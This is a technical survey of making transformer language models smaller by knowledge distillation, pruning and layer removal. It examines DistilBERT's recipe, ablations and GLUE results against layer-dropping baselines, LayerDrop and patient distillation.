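# Making Transformers Smaller by Knowledge Distillation and Sparse Approximation: Methods, Costs and Limits

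## What is being compressed, and how the result is judged

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into vectors of numbers, one for each word or word fragment, and makes its predictions from them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost every large language model since then has used it. Every request to a large transformer takes a lot of memory and time. Model compression is the search for a network that uses less memory or time and does nearly the same job.

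Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large trained one, the teacher. Sparse approximation sets many of the large model's own weights to zero, chosen so that the network still computes nearly the same thing. Removing weights or whole parts of a trained network is usually called pruning. Engineers often combine these methods with quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

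### Inside a transformer

The software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector for each in a large table called the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector a layer produces for a token is called that token's hidden state. The length of this vector is the model's width, which usually stays the same across layers.

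Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and compares one token's query with the keys of the others. The comparison scores become proportions that sum to one, and the block adds up the values in those proportions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and the softmax turns scores into proportions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices, and a fourth matrix combines their results. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It uses one matrix to expand the token's vector, typically to four times the width, applies a simple nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to shrink the vector back. Each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so if a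 layer is removed, the next one still receives a vector of the right length with much of the expected content. This is why removing whole layers has a chance of working.

The original translation model had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Many later models keep only one of the two. When an encoder processes a token, it can use the tokens on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained *BERT*, the best-known encoder, mainly by selecting 15% of the tokens in a text, masking most of those, and having the network predict the originals. To fine-tune BERT for a task, a developer adds a small output layer and trains the whole network further on labelled examples, which produces a separate copy of the model for each task.

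In a decoder, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This restriction allows the model to generate text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the input, and runs the model again. A mistake by a compressed decoder therefore stays in its input for the rest of the text, whereas a compressed encoder that errs gets only one label wrong.

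### Where the parameters and the running cost lie

Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are entries in its weight matrices. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the count for a standard transformer, excluding embeddings, as about 12 × layers × width². Attention contributes four of the 12 in that formula and the feed-forward block contributes eight. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has 12 layers and a width of 768, so the formula gives 85 million parameters. Its embedding table of 30,000 tokens adds 23 million more, and the official total is 110 million. Removing half the layers would shrink the model by only about 39%, because the embedding table stays.

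Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. For a decoder, though, the operation count is a poor predictor of speed. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, distinguish two phases. The decoder first reads the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic often limits speed. It then writes one token at a time, and memory limits speed because, for a single user, the chip must fetch all the weights again for each new token.

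Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured how closely decoding speed follows memory bandwidth. The decoder Qwen-2.5-7B has about 15 GB of weights, and a modest L4 GPU can move at most 300 GB per second, so each token needs at least about 51 milliseconds; the measured time was 62. On an H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, the model reached only 27% of the speed that bandwidth would allow, partly because launching each of many small operations takes a fixed time. A student with half the layers reduces both the bytes moved and the number of launches, whereas a sparse matrix can reduce only the bytes, and only if the software stores it compactly and skips the zeros. Chen's quantisation tests show how much the software matters. Four-bit weights should have cut memory traffic to a quarter. On the L4, one software package reduced the time per token from 62 milliseconds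 to 17, while another reduced it only to 59.

According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), a server that writes many texts together fetches the weights once per step for all of them, and above some batch size arithmetic becomes the limit for the weight matrices again. A busy server also has to hold a large key-value cache, the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. For Qwen-2.5-7B the cache takes 56 kilobytes per token, so sixteen conversations of 16,384 tokens fill about 15 GB, as much as the weights. At long context, the cache limits generation speed more than model size does, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Setting weights to zero doesn't shrink the cache, but removing layers does, because every layer keeps its own keys and values.

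### Distillation and soft targets

Training one model on another's outputs goes back to 2006, when Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil wanted to replace ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports that they compressed ensembles with thousands of simple components into a single shallow network that matched or beat them. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana later got shallow networks to learn what deep ones had learned, in some cases with no more parameters. A small network may therefore be able to represent a good solution that it would not find from the raw training data alone.

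Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard form. A classifier ends by computing a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher model receives a photograph of a car and outputs the logits 4 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot". At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the distribution is flatter, and the two wrong answers together now have about a third of the probability.

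These probabilities are the soft targets. If p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, both at the same temperature, training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. That has the same minimum as the KL divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The two quantities differ only by the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change. (KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping p and q gives a different training signal, a choice that matters for models that write text.)

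Soft targets add information about how the teacher ranks the wrong classes. Suppose a student swaps the teacher's logits for "truck" and "carrot", giving 4, 0 and 2. It still gives "car" a probability of 0.87, so a training label that reads only "car" produces the same loss for this student as for a perfect copy of the teacher. The KL divergence is 0 for the copy and 0.20 for the student that ranks "carrot" above "truck". At temperature 2, after the usual multiplication by T², the student's penalty is 0.62, about three times as large. Hinton and colleagues introduced that factor because the gradients from soft targets shrink roughly as 1/T². Without it, a higher temperature would reduce their weight relative to the ordinary loss on the true labels, which most recipes keep as a second term.

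Their first test used handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller one was trained to match the large network's soft targets at temperature 20, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network that made 146 errors was trained without regularisation (measures against overfitting), which might have produced some of the same gain. A speech recognition experiment gave a fairer comparison. A single model labelled 58.9% of sound frames correctly, an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%, and one student of the same size as the single model reached 60.8%. In another digit test, the researchers removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. After they corrected one bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from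 the probability the teacher assigned to 3 when shown other digits.

The best temperature for flattening the teacher's probabilities depends on the case. When Hinton and colleagues cut the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, perhaps because such a small network learns better when it ignores the teacher's least likely answers. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained decoders of up to 12.6 billion parameters and got their best students at temperature 1. They also note that researchers disagree about why distillation works. Possible explanations include the information in the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers, a regularising effect and less noise in training.

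### Pruning

Pruning is older than distillation. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla argued that the smallest weights in a trained network are not always the best ones to remove. They defined a weight's saliency as the rise in training error that deleting it would cause, and estimated it as ½hu², where u is the weight and h measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of only 0.1 and should be removed first.

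The procedure was to train the network, delete the weights with the lowest saliency, retrain, and repeat. Deleting about 60% of the parameters in a 2,578-parameter digit recogniser left its error almost unchanged after retraining. Removing an entire layer from an earlier network of 10,000 parameters halved its parameter count, and its classification error on new digits fell.

The estimate assumes that the damage from several deletions adds up. This held until about 30% of the weights had been deleted, then began to fail. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argued that this assumption often leads to removing the wrong weights, and also took into account the interactions between weights. But the table of interactions has one entry for every pair. For 2,600 parameters that is under seven million entries, and for seven billion it would be about 5 × 10¹⁹.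 Pruning a modern transformer therefore requires a way to estimate each weight's contribution with less computation and memory.

### The tests

Papers on compressed encoders mostly report scores on GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine English tasks assembled from existing datasets.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this a grammatical sentence? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
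| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive? | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy, F1 |
| QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 364,000 | accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | correlation with human ratings |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy |
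| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow with the pronoun filled in? | 634 | accuracy |

F1 balances false alarms against misses. The GLUE score averages all nine tasks, but Devlin and colleagues leave out WNLI, where a model that memorises the training examples scores poorly on the development set. Two "GLUE averages" may therefore cover different tasks.

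In SQuAD, the model receives a question and a Wikipedia passage and must find the stretch of text that answers the question. Its answers are scored by exact match and by F1 on the overlapping words. For decoders, the measure that takes the least compute is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems.

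Both are now easy for the best models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several score above 90 on MMLU and that recent reports on frontier models often omit it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point where a benchmark can no longer separate the top models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts 29 of that paper's 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. A saturated test can still expose a badly damaged model, but a good score on it is weaker evidence that the harder abilities survived compression.

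### Accuracy kept, cost saved, answers unchanged

The main criteria for judging a compressed model are how much accuracy it keeps, how much time and memory it saves, and whether it gives the same answers as the original. A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known claim in the field, that its model is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and retains 97% of BERT's performance. These figures don't show whether the two models give the same answers.

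Retention is the compressed model's score divided by the original's, and it overstates how much ability is kept on tasks where guessing earns points. If the original scores 90% on a balanced yes-or-no task and the compressed model scores 72%, retention is 80%. But random guessing would score 50%, so the compressed model has kept only 22 of the original's 40 points above chance. Retention doesn't have this problem on CoLA, where guessing scores zero. A GLUE average combines both kinds of score.

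Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. Two models that each score 90% can disagree on a fifth of the questions if they get different questions wrong. For a user who has already checked the teacher's behaviour, or relies on its stated confidence, those changed answers may matter more than the average score. Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity by how often the two models' top answers match and by the average KL divergence between their full distributions.

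Agreement needs a baseline too, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. A model with 75% accuracy must agree with one at 95% on at least 70% of questions, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore use the same procedure to distil a second student from a separately trained teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement comes from general accuracy rather than imitation.

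## Distilling during pre-training: the DistilBERT recipe

A developer can make a small encoder by fine-tuning BERT for a task and then training a student on that task's examples, but must repeat the distillation for every new task. Another option is to distil during pre-training, using unlabelled text, and then fine-tune the student as one would BERT. Sanh and colleagues at Hugging Face did this in 2019 to produce DistilBERT, which became the standard example of a distilled transformer.

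### Building the student

DistilBERT keeps BERT-base's width of 768 but has six layers instead of 12. Sanh and colleagues also removed the token-type embeddings, a pair of vectors that mark whether a token belongs to the first or second input sentence, and the pooler, a matrix applied to the first token's final hidden state. These two parts hold only about 0.6 million parameters, while the six missing layers account for 42.5 million. The removals leave 66 million of BERT-base's 110 million parameters, which is why DistilBERT is described as "40% smaller".

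DistilBERT has six layers and keeps BERT's width of 768. A student with twelve layers of width 543 would have as many parameters in its matrices and need about as much arithmetic per token. But layers have to run one after another, while a chip can do much of the multiplication inside a layer in parallel. Sanh and colleagues state, without publishing the measurements, that for a fixed number of parameters, width affects efficiency less than the number of layers does. Because the width is the same, a layer of BERT also fits into the student unchanged.

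DistilBERT starts with copies of half of BERT's layers. Sanh and colleagues say they took one layer out of two. According to *Less is More* (2022), the exact layers are 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12, which includes the first and last layers but skips both 6 and 7. Each copied layer after the first receives input from a different layer than it did in BERT. For example, the copy of layer 3 receives the output of layer 1 instead of layer 2. The network therefore needs more training before it works well.

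### The three losses

The training text is the same as BERT's: English Wikipedia and a collection of 11,038 unpublished books. Teacher and student process the same passages with some tokens masked, and training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = a · L_soft + b · L_mask + c · L_cos

L_soft is the standard loss on the teacher's soft targets. Each target is a distribution over a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so it can carry far more information about wrong answers than the output of a ten-class classifier. Sanh and colleagues give the example "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", with the next word masked. BERT assigns high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower probabilities to many other words that would fit, such as "future", "story" and "world", whereas the original text contains only one word at that position.

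L_mask is BERT's original loss for predicting masked words. According to Hugging Face's *Distil*, the guide that accompanies the training code, the code masks rare words more often than a uniform choice would.

L_cos compares the student's hidden state for a token with the teacher's:

L_cos = 1 − (h_S · h_T) / (|h_S| |h_T|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the loss is zero when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Both models have the same width, so the comparison needs no extra matrix to match the vectors' dimensions. The guide's single-GPU example sets the weights a, b and c to 5, 2 and 1, while its multi-GPU example weights the three losses equally.

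Sanh and colleagues took several training practices from RoBERTa, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained with more data and larger batches. They used batches of up to 4,000 examples, changed the masks during training, and dropped BERT's second pre-training task, judging whether one sentence follows another. The run took about 90 hours on eight V100 GPUs, or 720 GPU-hours. RoBERTa took a day on 1,024 such GPUs, about 34 times as much. This comparison favors distillation, because RoBERTa scores higher on GLUE than BERT, which in turn scores higher than DistilBERT, and because the 720 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher.

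### Results by task

The table gives GLUE development-set scores, each the median of five fine-tuning runs.

| Task | BERT-base | DistilBERT | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 56.3 | 51.3 | 91% |
| MNLI | 84.7 | 82.2 | 97% |
| MRPC | 88.6 | 87.5 | 99% |
| QNLI | 91.8 | 89.2 | 97% |
| QQP | 89.6 | 88.5 | 99% |
| RTE | 69.3 | 59.9 | 86% |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 98% |
| STS-B | 89.0 | 86.9 | 98% |
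| WNLI | 53.5 | 56.3 | 105% |
| Average | 79.5 | 77.0 | 97% |

(The paper prints 86.7 for BERT on MNLI. The 84.7 here comes from Hugging Face's own results, and only that figure is consistent with the average of 79.5.)

DistilBERT does almost as well as BERT on sentiment and on recognising paraphrases. It loses much more on grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and on RTE, an entailment task with little training data. Random guessing on RTE would score about 50%, so DistilBERT scores 9.9 points above chance, about half of BERT's 19.3.

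The drop of 9.4 points on RTE amounts to 26 of the 277 questions in its development set. Other evaluations also found large drops, which makes the small sample less of a concern. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020) reports 67.9 for BERT and 60.3 for DistilBERT. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from a more thorough search for good fine-tuning settings. That search raised both scores, but the gap grew to 12 points, with BERT at 78.2 and DistilBERT at 66.1.

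DistilBERT beats its teacher, BERT, on WNLI, but this is very unlikely to reflect ability. Its score of 56.3 is matched by the version of DistilBERT that distinguishes capital letters and by a baseline built on ELMo, an older encoder that isn't a transformer. The three models would score exactly the same if they all gave one identical answer to every question. Without WNLI, BERT averages 82.8 and DistilBERT 79.6. Retention falls only from 97% to 96%, but the gap grows by a quarter, from 2.5 to 3.1 points.

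Measuring gains from the ELMo baseline is also a stricter test than measuring from zero. ELMo averaged 68.7 on the same nine tasks. BERT improved on that by 10.8 points, and DistilBERT keeps 8.3 of those points, or 77%.

In September 2019, Hugging Face announced that DistilBERT reached 99% of BERT's GLUE performance. In January 2020, the company reported that a bug in its evaluation scripts had inflated scores on average, and it updated all its results. The updated figures supersede those in older articles.

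Sanh and colleagues also tested DistilBERT outside GLUE. In classifying IMDb film reviews, it was 92.8% accurate, against 93.5% for BERT. It lost more on SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a passage. BERT matched the reference answer exactly 81.2% of the time and had an F1 of 88.5, against 77.7% and 85.8 for DistilBERT. Distilling a second time during fine-tuning, with a BERT already fine-tuned on SQuAD as the teacher, raised DistilBERT's scores to 79.1% and 86.9, recovering about 40% of the loss on both measures. The paper's text gives much lower scores for this twice-distilled model than its table does, but Hugging Face's guide confirms the table's F1.

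Hugging Face later applied the recipe to other teachers, and retention varied with the teacher, the task and the data:

| Student | Test | Teacher | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | GLUE without WNLI | 86.4 | 82.3 |
| German DistilBERT | finding names in German news (F1) | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | entailment in English (accuracy) | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | entailment in Arabic (accuracy) | 66.4 | 59.1 |
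| DistilGPT2 | perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.3 | 21.1 |

DistilRoBERTa keeps 95% of its teacher's score after training on about a quarter as much text as RoBERTa. The multilingual results come from models fine-tuned only on English examples. Guessing among the three possible answers scores 33%, and the student keeps 92% of the teacher's margin over that baseline in English but 78% in Arabic. In this comparison, compression therefore harmed transfer to another language more than performance in the language used for fine-tuning. DistilGPT2 is a decoder, and its perplexity is 29% higher than its teacher's. The percentage of a score kept on classification tasks is a poor guide to how well a distilled model predicts text.

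### Which parts of the recipe matter

Sanh and colleagues also trained versions of the student with one ingredient missing, and compared their GLUE averages with that of the full recipe.

| Change to the recipe | Change in GLUE average |
|---|---|
| No soft targets | −2.96 |
| No cosine loss | −1.46 |
| No masked-word prediction | −0.31 |
| Random weights instead of copied layers | −3.69 |

Copying BERT's layers mattered most in this test, followed by soft targets. However, Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023), in *How to Distill your BERT*, later trained an equally good student from random weights. Predicting the true masked word added almost nothing, presumably because a teacher trained on the same text usually gives that word a high probability already. The 0.31-point gain is also too small to interpret with confidence, since the 2.8-point difference between BERT and DistilBERT on WNLI,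 which is probably meaningless, shifts the nine-task average by the same amount.

The ablation leaves out the most informative comparison, a six-layer model that starts from BERT's layers and continues ordinary masked-word training with neither distillation loss. Each version that drops one of those losses keeps the other. Sanh and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the copied layers directly, with no further pre-training. Without those two baselines, we can't credit the 97% to distillation.

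### Removing layers and only fine-tuning

Sajjad and colleagues tested the alternative that takes the least compute. They deleted layers from the finished BERT, attached a new output layer for the task, and fine-tuned the model for three epochs (passes through the task's training examples), with no teacher or extra pre-training. They fine-tuned DistilBERT with the same default settings, so the two models can be compared directly. The results below are for BERT without its top six layers, which has the same number of layers as DistilBERT and almost the same number of parameters.

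| Task | Questions in the test | BERT-base | Top six layers removed | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 87.1 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | 408 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 85.1 |
| RTE | 277 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Average | | 86.2 | 83.3 | 83.4 |

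The averages are practically equal. The largest differences, on MRPC and RTE, point in opposite directions and come from only 20 and 13 questions. Sajjad and colleagues tested changes of this size on RTE for significance and found that even a five-point drop could be due to chance. Without these two tasks, the averages are 87.6 for the cut-down BERT and 87.7 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT leads by 1.4 points on QNLI and 0.7 on MNLI, where the results are more reliable. It has no lead on QQP, the largest test, and trails on STS-B. Sajjad and colleagues left out CoLA, one of the tasks on which DistilBERT lost most, because its scores varied too much between runs.

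The same thing happened with RoBERTa. RoBERTa without its top six layers averages 89.2 over five tasks, and DistilRoBERTa averages 89.0. This comparison is slightly less reliable because the DistilRoBERTa scores match Hugging Face's own results, so they probably come from a different fine-tuning set-up.

The choice of layers to remove matters a great deal. When the top six are removed, each remaining layer still receives the input it had during pre-training, and only the new output layer has to adapt to reading from layer 6. Earlier research had also found that the top layers specialise in the pre-training task, which a classifier no longer needs. Removing the bottom layers gave the worst results in every model Sajjad and colleagues tried. Removing six alternating layers also made BERT much worse, perhaps because they included some lower layers. DistilBERT starts from nearly that alternating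 pattern, so some of its 720 GPU-hours probably went to repairing damage that a different choice of layers would have avoided.

The number of layers that can be removed also varies widely by task. BERT can lose seven of its 12 layers and stay within 1% of its full score on QQP, but only three on MNLI and one on QNLI. A developer who only needs to detect duplicate questions can therefore remove more layers than DistilBERT does, whereas six layers may already be too few for a harder task. Layers can also be removed from DistilBERT itself, up to a point. Removing two of its six layers lowered the seven-task average by 0.75 points, but that average includes a gain on RTE that looks like luck, and both MNLI and QNLI fell by 2.4 points. Removing three lowered MNLI by 4.7 points and MRPC by 7.6.

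### Small models trained from scratch, and LayerDrop

Another baseline is a six-layer model trained without a teacher or copied weights. Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) found in *Well-Read Students Learn Better* that compact models built by ordinary pre-training and then ordinary fine-tuning are competitive. They improved the results further by adding a distillation step between the two, in which a fine-tuned teacher labelled extra text.

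*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) compared such models with DistilBERT and with its own method, LayerDrop, which prepares a network for pruning during training. At each training step, the software skips each layer with a fixed probability, 0.2 in these experiments, so the other layers learn to work without it. After training, a developer removes every other layer and fine-tunes the remaining network. To keep r of N layers, a skipping probability of 1 − r/N makes training resemble the final network. For half the layers this is 0.5, which Fan and colleagues recommend for very small models.

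The table shows six-layer models pre-trained on books and Wikipedia. Its last row gives the final DistilBERT scores from Sanh and colleagues. Fan and colleagues compared their models with an early DistilBERT, which Hugging Face soon replaced with a better one.

| Six-layer model | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained from scratch | 81.9 | not given | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained from scratch | 82.3 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
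| RoBERTa with LayerDrop, cut from 12 layers | 82.9 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| DistilBERT, early version | 81.6 | 85.5 | 92.7 |
| DistilBERT, final version | 82.2 | 89.2 | 91.3 |

Fan and colleagues concluded that DistilBERT sometimes does worse than a model of the same size trained from scratch. The early version's weak QNLI result has been superseded, but the final version still shows no clear advantage over models trained without a teacher. These scores come from several research groups that fine-tuned their models differently, so differences of half a point mean little.

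More data helped more than any of these methods. When Fan and colleagues trained the LayerDrop model on a larger collection that included news and web pages, its six-layer version rose from 82.9 to 84.1 on MNLI. The three-layer version rose from 78.6 to 82.2, as good as DistilBERT, which has twice as many layers.

LayerDrop is attractive in practice because one training run yields networks of any depth. A 16-layer decoder cut to eight layers had a perplexity of 20.8 with no retraining, and fine-tuning improved it only to 20.6. But LayerDrop has to be used from the start of training, and Sajjad and colleagues question whether encoders need it. Their ordinary RoBERTa without its top six layers scored 84.4 on MNLI and 90.0 on QNLI, higher than the LayerDrop model in the table. Much of that lead may come from data, since the public RoBERTa was also trained on the larger collection. Compared with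 the LayerDrop model trained on more data, RoBERTa leads by only 0.3 points on MNLI and 0.5 on QNLI, and it trails by 1.2 on SST-2.

The two papers reached different conclusions about removing the top half of a network because they tested different setups. Fan and colleagues found it especially harmful, but they tested a decoder without retraining it, and its last layers prepare the prediction of the next word. Sajjad and colleagues found it the best option after discarding the prediction step and fine-tuning a new output layer. Removing the top half is therefore sensible for a classifier but a poor choice for a model that must keep producing text.

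### What the extra training buys

In the ablation, soft targets add about three GLUE points at a fixed training budget. Comparisons with other six-layer models suggest that a larger budget, or a better choice of layers to keep, can make up most of that difference. In 2019, distillation mainly reduced the compute needed to reach a result that other methods could also reach, and perhaps added a point on tasks like QNLI.

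It also produced a complete language model. DistilBERT can still fill in masked words, whereas BERT's original prediction step expects vectors from layer 12 and would not work properly on those from layer 6. This matters to a developer who wants to continue pre-training on, say, medical text before fine-tuning. (The official description, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base model (uncased)*, also lists judging whether one sentence follows another as a possible use. The training left that task out, so the model is a poor choice for it.)

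Anyone who just needs a small English encoder can download Hugging Face's DistilBERT weights for free, so the training cost doesn't matter to them. A company that wants to shrink its own encoder, trained on its own documents or in another language, would have to pay for the distillation itself. Removing the encoder's top layers instead takes an afternoon, and Sajjad and colleagues recommend this as the baseline that any distilled model should beat.

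### DistilBERT beside newer encoders

DistilBERT remains a common reference point. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), for instance, includes it among eight public encoders that it fine-tunes on GLUE tasks. But DistilBERT has fallen behind newer encoders as a choice for new projects. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained a family of encoders called Ettin on up to two trillion tokens and evaluated older models with the same procedure. Shtopko and colleagues used that procedure in November 2026 to evaluate EdgeCoder-31M, an eight-layer encoder trained on about one trillion tokens. It was trained mainly to detect which words in a text a small generator had replaced.

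The GLUE averages below exclude WNLI. MTEB tests text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text and let software search or group texts by meaning.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Distilled? | GLUE | MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | yes | 81.5 | 52.7 |
| Ettin-32m | 32 | no | 83.5 | 50.9 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 82 | yes | 83.8 | 51.8 |
| MiniLM-L12 | 33 | yes | 84.6 | 51.3 |
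| BERT-base | 110 | no | 84.7 | 52.9 |
| EdgeCoder-31M | 31 | no | 86.0 | 51.1 |
| Ettin-68m | 68 | no | 87.2 | 52.6 |

DistilBERT keeps 96% of BERT's score here too, which agrees with the 2019 figures once WNLI is excluded. But BERT is no longer a high standard. Ettin-68m, which is about DistilBERT's size, beats DistilBERT by 5.7 points and BERT by 2.5. EdgeCoder-31M also beats both, with less than half of DistilBERT's parameters. About 70% of its lead over DistilBERT comes from CoLA and RTE, the tasks on which distillation had lowered scores the most. The two models tie at 92.2 on SST-2 and are 0.3 points apart on QQP, so a developer with a simple classification task and plenty of labelled examples would gain little accuracy by switching.

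DistilBERT remains more competitive on embeddings, with an average MTEB score within 0.2 points of BERT's and slightly above Ettin-68m's. But it scores lower than Ettin-68m on a test of code search (47.9 against 75.1) and on finding long documents (23.7 against 30.1). DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, while Weller and colleagues trained Ettin on texts of up to 8,000 tokens.

The newer models also differ from DistilBERT in their data, training task and shape, so none of this counts against distillation itself. Ettin-68m, for example, is deep and narrow, with 19 layers of width 512, whereas Sanh and colleagues chose a shallow, wide design for speed. MiniLM-L12, a distilled model from 2020, still beats the undistilled Ettin-32m by 1.1 points, although Weller and colleagues point out that MiniLM-L12 has nearly twice as many parameters outside the embedding table.

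Researchers also continue to distil small encoders where a strong teacher exists but no good small model does. *TiME* (2025) distils a large multilingual encoder, XLM-R-Large, into small models that each handle one language. The best of these students keep 98.4% of the teacher's average score over seven languages, and more than 99% in Irish, which has little text for training a model from scratch.

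## Matching the teacher's hidden layers: patient distillation and its successors

A 12-layer teacher produces 12 hidden states for every token, but ordinary distillation trains the student only on soft targets and true labels. In *Patient Knowledge Distillation for BERT Model Compression*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2019) also trained the student to reproduce some of the teacher's hidden states. They did this while fine-tuning for a single task, so patient distillation does not need the long training run on general text that DistilBERT does.

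Sun and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's hidden states because they suspected that soft targets alone led to overfitting. A six-layer student trained on the soft targets of a fine-tuned BERT-base came close to its teacher on the training examples, but its accuracy on held-out QNLI and MNLI examples soon stopped improving. On a task with two or three possible answers, the soft targets are only two or three numbers per example, and a student can reproduce them on familiar examples without learning anything that works on new ones. A hidden state of BERT-base has 768 numbers, so matching it constrains the student much more. When the student was also trained to match hidden states, its accuracy on held-out examples kept rising for longer.

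### The loss and the choice of layers

The patient loss has three parts:

L = (1 − α) · L_label + α · L_soft + β · L_hidden

L_label is the usual loss on the true labels, and L_soft is the loss on the teacher's soft targets. The number α sets the balance between them, and β sets the weight of the new part:

L_hidden = Σⱼ | sⱼ / |sⱼ| − tⱼ / |tⱼ| |²

Here sⱼ is the hidden state from the student's layer j, and tⱼ is the one from the teacher layer paired with it. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. Suppose the student's vector is (3, 4) and the teacher's is (4, 3). Both have length 5, so they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A student vector of (6, 8) would give the same loss. This squared distance is always twice DistilBERT's cosine loss, which would be 0.04 here, so the new part is the choice of hidden states to compare.

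BERT's input begins with a special classification token, and a task's output layer reads only that token's final hidden state. Sun and colleagues compared hidden states for this token alone because using every token would take more computation and might add noise.

A six-layer student has five layers to match, since the sixth feeds the output layer and L_soft already covers it. One version, PKD-Skip, pairs these five with the teacher's layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. PKD-Last pairs them with layers 7 to 11, on the assumption that the top layers hold the most useful information. PKD-Skip scored slightly higher, with 81.5% against 80.9% on MNLI and 89.0% against 88.2% on QNLI.

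### What the extra signal gained

Every student in the comparison started with copies of the first six layers of pre-trained BERT, so the model in the "fine-tuning only" row below is the same kind that Sajjad and colleagues tested when they removed BERT's top six layers. The first six columns give accuracy on the official GLUE test sets. RACE consists of four-option reading questions from school English exams.

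| Model | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, fine-tuning only | 80.4 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 54.3 |
| Six layers, ordinary distillation | 80.2 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 91.5 | 64.7 | 80.6 | 58.7 |
| Six layers, patient distillation | 81.5 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 65.5 | 79.9 | 60.3 |
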